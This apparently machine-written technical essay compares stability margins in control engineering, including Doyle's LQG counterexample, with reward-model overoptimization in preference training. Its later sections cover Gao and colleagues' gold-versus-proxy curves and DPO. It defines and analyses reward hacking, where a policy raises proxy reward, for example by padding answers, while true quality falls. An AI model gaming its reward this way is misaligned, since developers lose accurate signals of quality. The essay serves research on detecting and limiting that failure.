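# Does Optimizing Hard Against a Learned Preference Model Destroy Robustness Margins?

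## Stability margins and learned reward models

Control engineers design devices such as thermostats, autopilots and chemical reactor regulators to steer physical systems. In preference learning, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a language model to produce the kind people preferred. Designers in both fields usually optimize against an estimate. An autopilot acts on an estimate of the aircraft's motion because its sensors measure only part of it. A language model is trained to maximize a score from a second network estimating human preferences, because human judgments are too expensive to collect for every response.

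Estimates are always somewhat wrong. Control engineers have a standard measure, the stability margin, of how wrong an estimate can be before the optimized result is worse than no optimization at all. Preference learning has no equally standard measure, though it is possible to define a candidate.

### Feedback and its margins

The *Introduction* chapter of Laurent Lessard's course notes on control starts with the example of adjusting a shower's temperature. In open-loop control, a person turns the knob to a remembered setting and waits, which works only if the pipes and the cold supply behave as they did last time. In feedback, or closed-loop control, the person feels the water with a hand and turns the knob to reduce the error, which is the difference between the temperature they feel and the one they want. The person is the controller, and the shower and its pipes are the plant, the physical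 system being controlled. The simplest feedback rule, which also works in an unfamiliar shower, is to turn the knob in proportion to the error. The constant of proportionality is called the gain.

The trouble is that hot water takes time to arrive. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, puts the whole situation into one line:

dT/dt = −k T(t − d)

Here T is the difference between the actual and the ideal temperature, k is the gain and d is the delay in seconds. The temperature changes now according to what the bather felt d seconds ago. The behavior depends on the product kd. Below 1/e, about 0.37, the water settles smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, it swings between hot and cold, but the swings die away. Above π/2 the swings grow, and the result is worse than if the bather had left the tap alone. A longer pipe increases d and a more impatient bather increases k, so either can push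 kd above π/2.

The reason is easier to see if we treat the swing as a wave. A correction should oppose the error, but if it arrives half a cycle late, a phase lag of 180 degrees, the error has changed sign and the correction adds to it. The oscillation still dies out if the correction comes back around the loop weaker than the swing that prompted it, but sustains itself if the correction comes back equally strong. As Bechhoefer (2005) explains in *Feedback for physicists*, instability therefore sets in when the loop has a gain of 1 and a lag of 180 degrees at the same frequency. Sensors take time to read and heat takes time to spread, so almost every physical system lags that much at some frequency, which limits the usable gain. Moving a thermometer closer to the heater raises that limit.

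Margins measure how far the loop is from that point. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can increase before the loop becomes unstable, measured at the frequency where the lag is 180 degrees. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured at the frequency where the gain is 1. For the shower equation, the gain margin is π/(2kd), and the phase margin is 90 degrees minus kd, with kd converted from radians to degrees. With a delay of 5 seconds and a k of 0.1 per second, kd is 0.5, so the gain margin is about 3.1 and the phase margin about 61 degrees. The tap could be three times as powerful as the bather supposes, or the delay three times as long, and the water would still settle. Doubling the gain reduces the margins to about 1.6 and 33 degrees. Bechhoefer's rule of thumb is a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase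 margin of at least 45 degrees, which only the lower gain satisfies.

Stability margins protect a feedback loop against errors in the model of the plant. The chapter *Stability margins* in Lessard's notes gives the example of a plant whose feedback loop is stable for any controller gain between 0 and 11. An engineer who sets the gain to 1 has a gain margin of 11, so the real plant can respond up to 11 times as strongly as the model predicts before the loop becomes unstable. Each margin, however, allows for only one kind of error at a time. Raising the gain in this example to about 3.2 uses up roughly half of the gain margin (on a logarithmic scale) and also shrinks the phase margin. The loop can therefore become unstable if the plant is both stronger and slower than its model, even when each error alone is within its margin.

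### Optimal control on an estimated state

The bather's rule had one number to tune by feel. Optimal control replaces the tuning with a calculation. The engineer describes the plant by its state x, a list of the quantities that determine its future behavior (for an aircraft, its speeds, angles and rates of turn), and by a linear model dx/dt = Ax + Bu, in which u is the control input. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the controller that minimizes a quadratic cost:

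J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt, solved by u = −Kx

The matrix Q penalizes deviations from the target, and R penalizes control effort. K is the matrix of gains computed from A, B, Q and R.

LQR needs the full state, and real sensors seldom supply it. They deliver a measurement y, equal to Cx plus noise, where the matrix C describes which parts of the state the sensors pick up. The Kalman filter fills in the rest. It runs a copy of the plant model alongside the plant and keeps correcting the copy by the mismatch between the actual and the predicted measurement:

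dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

Here x̂ is the estimate of the state, and L sets how much each measurement changes it. L should be small when the sensors are noisy. If the noise is Gaussian and the engineer has specified its strength correctly, the filter's L gives the smallest possible mean squared error.

Linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG, joins the two by feeding the estimate to the regulator:

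u = −K x̂

The separation principle shows that, in the linear, Gaussian case, an engineer can design the estimator and the feedback law separately, and no other controller will achieve a lower average cost than the two combined. Calculating the feedback gain K and the estimator gain L both require the plant model, but only K depends on the cost and only L depends on the noise. The combined controller acts on its estimate as if it were the true value, which is called certainty equivalence. It does not need to act more cautiously when the estimate is poor, and its estimator does not need to be designed around the errors that raise the cost most.

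In their lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström give reasons for the popularity of LQG: the method is automatic, it handles many inputs and outputs, and it suited the space program and aircraft design, where good models are often available. Good models matter because the optimality proof assumes that the matrices A, B and C in the filter match those of the real plant. The proof gives no guarantee about a plant that differs from its model, and in 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published a counterexample in which the margins of an LQG loop shrink toward zero.

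### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference learning also has an estimator and an optimizer, which developers usually build one after the other. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey the standard procedure from a statistical perspective. The procedure starts with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written answers. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response y for each prompt x. The starting model is the reference policy, written π₀ here.

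Annotators then compare responses. Choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing a good one, especially for qualities such as tone that have no single correct version. One example in the survey asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, but the annotator preferred another model's longer reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The record of that choice contains the prompt, the two responses and which of them won, but not whether the annotator liked the correct name, the caution or just the length.

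To turn such records into scores, developers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the difference between two rewards fixes the probability that one response beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers commonly make one by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a new layer that outputs a single number. They then train the network to maximize the log-likelihood of the recorded choices, which is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all the comparisons. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change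 them, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

This estimate can be wrong if there are too few comparisons or if the network cannot represent what people care about. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, but Liu and colleagues point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. More data of the same kind would not fix that last problem.

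### Optimizing the policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for a policy π that scores well without moving too far from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the new policy's responses. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those same responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that the old one would rarely have produced. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

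This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A one-point advantage in score therefore multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A small β magnifies small differences in score, including those caused by errors in the reward model.

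Developers cannot list every possible response, so they approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. Early large systems usually used proximal policy optimization, which samples responses, scores them and shifts the policy toward the better ones while limiting the size of each update. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the ratio of π to π₀, so it still estimates a reward implicitly.

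A much simpler optimizer leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-n sampling the policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. A larger n means harder optimization. The selected response follows a different distribution from an ordinary sample, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a formula for how different:

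KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows with the logarithm of n, so each further step away from the reference policy requires many more samples than the last.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and three kinds of failure

The score from the reward model is the proxy reward. True quality is how people would judge a response on careful reflection, and measuring it throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a synthetic setup that other researchers have since adopted. They replaced the human annotators with a large reward model, whose score, the gold reward, counts as true quality by definition. This gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the policy optimizes against the proxy. The experimenter can then measure both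 scores at every stage. However, the gold model is itself a learned network, and its scores also differ from human judgment.

The literature has several names for what goes wrong when the two rewards diverge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats reward gaming, reward overoptimization and specification gaming as synonyms for reward hacking or as closely related terms, but some of them are worth distinguishing.

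Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) applies the term to any behavior that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Padding an answer because the reward model favors length would qualify if it made the answer worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead applies the term to the policy as a whole, when a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than the base policy. Its definition also requires the proxy to correlate with true reward under the base policy. For instance, average traffic speed correlates with short commutes under normal driving, but that correlation breaks if self-driving cars raise the average by blocking the on-ramps. Without this requirement, deliberately maximizing the opposite of the true reward would count as reward hacking.

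Overoptimization is the regime in which increasing proxy reward lowers true quality. An overoptimized policy has not necessarily hacked its reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, which requires true quality to be lower than the reference policy's. If quality rises to a peak and then declines, a policy a little past the peak is overoptimized but still better than the reference policy. The developer has lost part of the benefit of training and would have to keep optimizing for some time to lose the rest.

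Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task, so a held-out test set reveals the problem. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning proxy reward, and it may earn just as much on new prompts. A held-out set scored by the same reward model would not reveal the problem. The two problems can occur together, since a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons has more flaws for a policy to exploit.

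### Error tolerance

A counterpart to a stability margin has to connect the size of the reward model's error with the outcome of optimization. The connection starts from an identity. Call the amount by which the reward model overstates a response's true quality its overestimate. Then:

gain in true quality = gain in proxy reward − growth in the average overestimate

Suppose training raises the proxy reward by 2 points, and the reward model overrates the reference policy's responses by 0.2 on average. If it overrates the optimized policy's responses by 1.5, true quality rises by 0.7. If it overrates them by 2.5, true quality falls by 0.3. An error that is the same for every response cancels out.

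Error tolerance is the largest ε for which every reward model with an error up to ε produces an optimized policy of higher true quality than the reference policy π₀. Its value depends on the reference policy, the optimization method, the optimization strength (β or n) and the measure of error. The definition covers every such reward model because two models with the same average error can have opposite effects, one improving the policy and the other making it worse, depending on which responses they misjudge.

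Most of the difficulty is in choosing how to measure the reward model's error. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is convenient, but those comparisons come from the responses that annotators happened to see. Optimization changes which responses the policy produces, and Liu and colleagues stress that the error that matters is the error on the responses the optimizer ends up selecting. Another option is to bound the error on every possible response. If no score is off by more than ε, the overestimate can grow by at most 2ε, so a run that gains 2 proxy points is sure to have improved the policy whenever ε is below 1. But such a bound rarely holds. Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases proxy and true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts somewhere. They instead measure the correlation between the two rewards on the base policy's behavior, and combine it with a measure of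 how far the optimized policy has moved to derive a lower limit on the change in true reward. This looks like the most promising of the three approaches, since a developer can estimate the correlation before optimizing anything, although this requires some human labels.

Error tolerance still differs in kind from a gain margin. Gain and phase margins concern stability. Outside them, a disturbance feeds on itself, and the swings grow until a valve hits its stop or something breaks. Preference training usually treats each prompt as a separate problem, with no signal passing from one response to the next, so an error beyond the tolerance means that the policy writes worse answers than the model the developer started with. The tolerance also depends partly on the standard the developer chooses. A developer could reasonably demand more than an improvement on the reference policy, which would make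 the tolerance smaller. An engineer can calculate a gain margin from a plant model or from measurements of the plant's response, but error tolerance depends on true quality, which, outside synthetic experiments, only people can judge.

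## How optimal control lost its guaranteed margins

Engineers designed feedback loops around gain and phase margins well before LQR and LQG existed, but the optimal control theory of the 1960s left margins out. Safonov and Fan (1997) recall in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* that by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the older methods. Between 1975 and 1978, researchers proved that LQR has generous margins even with many inputs, and then John Doyle showed that LQG guarantees none.

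### Warnings and disappointing studies

In their 1971 paper *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran had already argued that a controller with several feedback loops needs an adequate stability margin when the loop gains change "in all combinations". They objected that optimal control theory had not addressed this.

Standard practice did not address it either. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the US military specification for flight control, which required engineers to vary the gain and phase of one feedback path while holding the others at their nominal values. But when a plane climbs or speeds up, the air pressure on all its control surfaces changes, and so does their effectiveness.

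Lehtomaki and colleagues also give an example of what a conventional test can miss. Two inputs each control one state, but the second input also affects the first state 50 times as strongly as the first input does. With simple negative feedback, the usual plot suggests an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 106 degrees. Yet if 8% of the first input signal leaks into the second with its sign reversed, the system reaches the edge of instability.

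The first large applications of LQG, both design studies, went badly. In a classified study, Systems Control Inc. designed an LQG controller to hold a Trident submarine at depth. In simulations of moderately rough seas, the submarine unexpectedly surfaced. A second study applied LQG to the F-8C Crusader, a jet aircraft. Its published report includes an admission of "certain theoretical weaknesses" and of a need for "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the design.

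Safonov and Fan blame both disappointments on inadequate attention to stability margins in systems with several loops. The Trident study was classified, so the public account depends on later recollections. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that the loop became unstable when one of the submarine's two actuators saturated, meaning it reached its maximum output. For large signals, saturation acts like a drop in gain, which can destabilize even a controller that measures the full state, so the failure doesn't show that the Kalman filter was at fault.

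### Why LQR has margins

The LQR guarantee follows from the equation that determines the controller. If we cut the loop at the input of a single-input plant and inject a sine wave of frequency ω, the signal travels through the plant and the controller and returns to the cut with a different amplitude and phase. The complex number L(jω) represents both changes. Its magnitude is the loop's gain at that frequency, and its angle is the phase shift. (The filter gain is also called L, but here the loop's response is always written with its frequency.) The loop can sustain an oscillation on its own when the gain is 1 and the lag is 180 degrees, which means L(jω) = −1. As ω varies, L(jω) traces a curve called the Nyquist plot. Gradually changing the gain or phase of a stable loop can make it unstable only when this curve passes through −1.

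For LQR, the curve always stays at least one unit away from that point. The gain matrix is K = R⁻¹BᵀP, where P solves the Riccati equation:

AᵀP + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹BᵀP = 0

Let v = (jωI − A)⁻¹B, which is the response of the state to a unit sine wave at the input. The controller multiplies the state by K, so L(jω) = Kv. Now multiply the Riccati equation by v on the right and by its conjugate transpose v* on the left. The definition of v implies that Av = jωv − B, and substituting this makes the terms in jω cancel. With BᵀP = RK, what remains is:

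R(|L(jω)|² + L(jω) + L(jω)*) = v*Qv

Adding R to both sides completes the square:

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + v*Qv/R

The quantity |1 + L(jω)| is the distance from the curve to −1. The last term is the ratio of the penalty on the state's swings to the penalty on the input that produced them. It can't be negative, because Q never gives a deviation from the target a negative penalty, so |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency. This is the return difference inequality, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1964.

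Both margins follow from the fact that the curve L(jω) cannot enter the circle of radius 1 around −1. If the real plant responds m times as strongly as the model, the curve becomes mL(jω), which passes through −1 wherever L(jω) passes through −1/m. The circle covers the real axis from −2 to 0, and −1/m lies in that interval for every m above 1/2. The loop therefore stays stable however far the gain rises, and until it falls to half its nominal value.

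The phase margin depends on the points where the curve has a gain of 1, because a pure phase shift can move only those points to −1. Such a point is at distance 1 from the origin, so if an angle θ separates it from −1, the distance between them is 2 sin(θ/2). This distance has to be at least 1, so θ is at least 60 degrees.

The same geometry works for smaller distances. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that if a curve stays at least α from −1, with α below 1, its gain can vary between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 − α), and its phase by up to 2 arcsin(α/2). University of Illinois' *Nyquist Plots for Margins* calls the curve's smallest distance from −1 the disk margin. This single number is convenient because it also limits the damage from simultaneous gain and phase errors.

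### Conditions of the guarantee

Brian Anderson and John Moore's 1971 textbook gave the gain and phase margins for plants with one input. Wong's MIT master's thesis, *On the Interaction Structure of Linear Multi-Input Feedback Control Systems* (1975), extended the gain result to plants with several inputs. It showed that the system stays stable if the gain in each input channel falls by up to half or rises by any amount, even if all the channels change at once. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) added the phase result, a shift of up to 60 degrees in every channel. Despite "LQG" in the title, this guarantee is for controllers that measure the full state.

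These results answered much of the 1971 objection. In the example with the leaking input, an LQR controller that makes the system settle just as fast remains stable however large the leak is. But the results didn't answer Rosenbrock and McMorran's point that LQR does not guarantee stability if the gain falls to zero, even for a plant that is stable on its own. A saturated or broken actuator can reduce the gain well below one half.

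The guarantee also requires the matrix R, which penalizes control effort, to be diagonal when there are several inputs. Lehtomaki and colleagues construct an LQR controller with a non-diagonal R that an arbitrarily small error can destabilize. Bernhardsson and Åström note that the cost must not contain a cross term multiplying state by input. The controller must also operate in continuous time, because a digital controller that samples the state and then holds its output adds lag. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, extended the same margins to a class of nonlinear plants, but they too assumed that sensors measure every state.

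Even then, the guarantee applies better to the model than to the hardware. A curve that stays outside the circle at every frequency must approach the origin with a lag of about 90 degrees, so the loop's gain falls only in proportion to 1/ω. In physical systems, the gain falls at least as fast as 1/ω², with a lag of 180 degrees or more. An LQR loop on real equipment will therefore enter the circle at some high frequency that the model doesn't cover.

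How much that matters depends on how fast the controller is. A delay of τ seconds causes a phase lag proportional to ωτ at frequency ω, so a very short delay uses up a fast loop's 60 degrees of phase margin. This may help explain why Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, wrote that the LQR guarantees "were of no practical value" and called the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly".

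### Doyle's counterexample

In the 1970s the guarantee still looked like evidence that optimal design was robust by nature, and it was natural to hope that LQG would inherit it. Wong and Athans (1975) were careful on this point. They reported that LQG designs worked very well when the models were fairly accurate, but they called stability under large changes in the plant an open research area. Doyle settled the matter in 1978 with a two-page note and a plant with only two states:

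dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The control input u affects the second state, which affects the first, and the sensor measures only the first. The same random disturbance w, of intensity σ, acts on both states, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially.

The cost is the integral of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². A large q makes control effort cheap relative to deviations, so the controller reacts strongly. A large σ means that disturbances are strong relative to sensor noise, so the filter gives more weight to its measurements and less to its own predictions. For this plant the optimal gains have simple formulas:

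u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q)

filter correction to each estimate = d(y − x̂₁), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the real plant respond to the input with strength m, so that mu replaces u in the second equation. The controller and the filter still use the nominal value, m = 1. Two plant states and two estimates make four variables, whose behavior depends on the roots of a polynomial of degree four:

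s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 + (1 − m)df]

The loop is stable only if every root has a negative real part, and this in turn requires every coefficient to be positive. Only the last two coefficients contain m. The constant term is positive when

m < 1 + 1/(df)

and the coefficient of s is positive when

m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df).

As d and f grow, both limits approach 1. With q = σ = 1, the product df is 17.9, and the loop becomes unstable if the plant's gain is just 5.6% higher than in its model.

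Positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient. When q = σ = 1, the second condition would allow m to fall to 0.875, but the full Routh-Hurwitz test for a polynomial of degree four puts the lower limit at about 0.92 and leaves the upper limit unchanged. The table gives the exact ranges for three settings, along with the LQR ranges for the same plant with both states measured. The LQR loop is stable for every m above 2/f.

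| q and σ | f and d | LQR stable for | LQG stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | m above 0.47 | m from 0.92 to 1.056 |
| 60 | 10 | m above 0.20 | m from 0.93 to 1.01 |
| 9,996 | 102 | m above 0.02 | m from 0.99 to 1.0001 |

In the two right-hand columns, the range of gain errors that LQR tolerates widens as the penalty on control effort falls, while the range for LQG, with the same plant and the same objective, shrinks to almost nothing. The gain margin therefore disappears when the controller acts on an estimate from the nominal model, and aggressive optimization alone does not destroy it.

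As LQR becomes more aggressive over the three rows, its phase margin rises from 62 to 89 degrees, but the loop becomes so much faster that the delay it can tolerate falls from 0.27 to 0.015 seconds.

At zero frequency, the LQG loop's Nyquist curve is at −df/(df + 1), only 1/(df + 1) from the critical point. That distance is 0.05 in the first row and 0.0001 in the last, whereas LQR guarantees at least 1. The phase margin is also poor, about 9 degrees in the first row.

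More cautious settings would not fix this design. As q and σ approach zero, f and d approach 4, because an unstable plant needs some minimum amount of feedback. The upper limit on m then rises only to 1.0625, well below the gain margin of 2 that Bechhoefer gives as a rule of thumb. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often raised q or σ as an ad hoc way to make a loop less sensitive, but in this system raising either one shrinks the margin.

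### How a wrong gain corrupts the estimate

LQG is always stable on the plant it was designed for, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *16.31 Feedback Control Systems* (2010) notes, and the reason for that also explains why it can fail on a slightly different one. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Leaving out noise, and writing L for the filter gain as before, subtracting the filter's equation from the plant's gives

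de/dt = (A − LC)e + (m − 1)Bu

When m = 1, the last term vanishes. The error then shrinks at a rate set by the filter, whatever the controller does, and the separation principle depends on this independence. When m differs from 1, every control action adds to the error, and the controller computes its next action from the faulty estimate. The mismatch has created a second feedback path that neither design calculation took into account. A larger f makes the control actions stronger, so they add more error.

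In Doyle's system, the filter also corrects its estimates in the wrong pattern for this kind of error. In its model, the disturbance w is the only source of unexpected motion, and it moves both states equally. When the measurement differs from the prediction, the filter therefore corrects both estimates by the same amount. This is the best response to a disturbance, but it is wrong when the plant is stronger than expected, because extra control strength pushes only on x₂.

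The Kalman filter has a guarantee that mirrors LQR's, on how much its internal correction loop can change before the estimate diverges. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that both guarantees still hold inside an LQG controller. However, the LQR margins apply at a point within the controller's calculations, while the errors that engineers worry about occur at the input or output of the physical plant.

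According to the same paper, the LQR margins would apply at the plant's input again if the filter's model changed along with the plant and all the gains stayed the same. In Doyle's example, the loop would then be stable for every m above 2/f, just as it is with both states measured. But this requires knowing the true plant, and margins are useful mainly when the plant isn't known exactly.

### What the counterexample proved

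A guarantee for LQG would have to hold for every plant, cost and noise level. Doyle's family of systems rules this out, because for any gain margin above 1, some choice of q and σ violates it. Doyle added that such cases are easy to construct for plants that are stable on their own, though his note does not give one. Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025), in *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications for finite-dimensional SISO control systems*, still start from the fact that neither the LQR nor the Kalman filter guarantee carries over to LQG.

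The robustness of LQG controllers varies widely across worked examples. MIT OpenCourseWare's *LQG Robustness* (2008) presents what it calls an extreme case, an inverted pendulum balanced on a moving cart. The loop is stable at the nominal gain, but a slight change in either direction makes it unstable, and this hardly depends on the weights in the cost function. In a milder example from UC Berkeley (2016), LQG has a gain margin of 3 and a phase margin of 33 degrees, while LQR has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 65 degrees. Estimation removes about half of the phase margin in that design but leaves it usable. According to Lehtomaki and colleagues, LQG in some cases even has better margins than the corresponding full-state controller.

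Doyle advised testing the margins of each design, as classical engineers had always done. As a possible remedy, he also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise and accepting a less accurate estimate. LQG gives designers no direct way to require a certain distance from −1, but H-infinity control later made this possible.

A robustness test has to change the plant, because a design can look fine in a simulation of the nominal plant even when its margins are poor. Lehtomaki and colleagues reproduce the Nyquist plot of a published LQG design whose phase margin is below 10 degrees, and they warn that the time responses of controllers with such poor margins can look quite reasonable.

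## What happens to true quality under harder optimization

Most of what researchers know about optimizing against a reward model comes from experiments, whereas Doyle could calculate exactly when his loop would become unstable. Many of these experiments follow the synthetic design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators.

### Curves for two optimizers

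The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxy models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy, a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, answered ordinary instructions. Gao and colleagues took pairs of its answers and always recorded the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They collected 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth to check the proxy models. They then optimized the policy against each proxy model, once with best-of-n sampling and once with reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold and proxy scores. To put the results on a common scale, they set the reference policy's average gold score to 0 and the standard deviation of gold scores to 1.

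With both optimizers, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

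Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) explain the square root in detail in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. Suppose the policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(tr), as in the exact solution for a KL penalty, where r is the proxy score and t is small. Average quality changes in proportion to t, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to t², so quality changes in proportion to √KL. The slope is √2 times the standard deviation of true quality times the correlation between true quality and the proxy score, so quality rises faster at first when the proxy correlates better with it.

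Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

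### Where the gain peaks and where it is gone

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β exp(α/β − 1).

The gain falls to zero when the expression in parentheses does, at d = α/β for best-of-n sampling and d = exp(α/β) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in plots, so the table uses illustrative round numbers.

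| | Best-of-n (α = 0.9, β = 0.3) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.5, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 2.25 (n about 25) | 20 |
| Gain at the peak | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| d where the gain is gone | 3 | 12.2 |
| KL where the gain is gone | 9 (n about 22,000) | 148 |

In this example, best-of-n sampling gives the best answers with 25 samples, and by 22,000 samples its answers are no better than a single random one. Beyond that point, the overestimate has grown by more than the proxy reward has, so the reward model's error exceeds the tolerance for that strength of optimization.

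Some features of the curves don't depend on the constants. The gain is gone at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n sampling, and at e², or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning. Both curves are also fairly flat near the top. At twice the KL divergence of the peak, best-of-n sampling loses 17% of the maximum gain and reinforcement learning loses 8%. A developer who can measure true quality only roughly can therefore still stop at a good point.

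KL divergence is not a fair way to compare the table's two columns, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. This is because each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced, while best-of-n sampling stays close to the reference policy. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

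### Noise and extrapolation

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for luck, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. That is disappointing, but quality never goes down. (Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution can behave differently.)

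Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons used to train a reward model, the model could learn that length is good without limit. Optimization would then push the policy toward answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. Under this explanation, noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and extrapolation produces the β term. This fits the curves, but the experiments did not separate the two causes.

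It also fits the effect of model size. Larger proxy models had a smaller β with both optimizers, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so the peak moved outward and upward. More data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy models did little better than chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

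Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score achievable at a given divergence.

### The same shape without a separate reward model

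Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gives the policy no explicit score to exploit, so it might prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same probability ratios. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones.

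The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fit about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula, and extrapolations that depend on the exact form deserve less trust.

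DPO can go wrong even though it has no explicit reward model, because comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. If one annotator prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the new policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the new policy gives A and B 49% each or gives them 1% each and puts the other 98% on response C, which no annotator has seen. In a small artificial problem where Rafailov and colleagues could follow every possible sequence, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

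### How much improvement a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget K, which is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

Improving true quality takes both enough preference data and enough freedom for the policy to move away from the reference policy, so increasing only one of them eventually stops helping.

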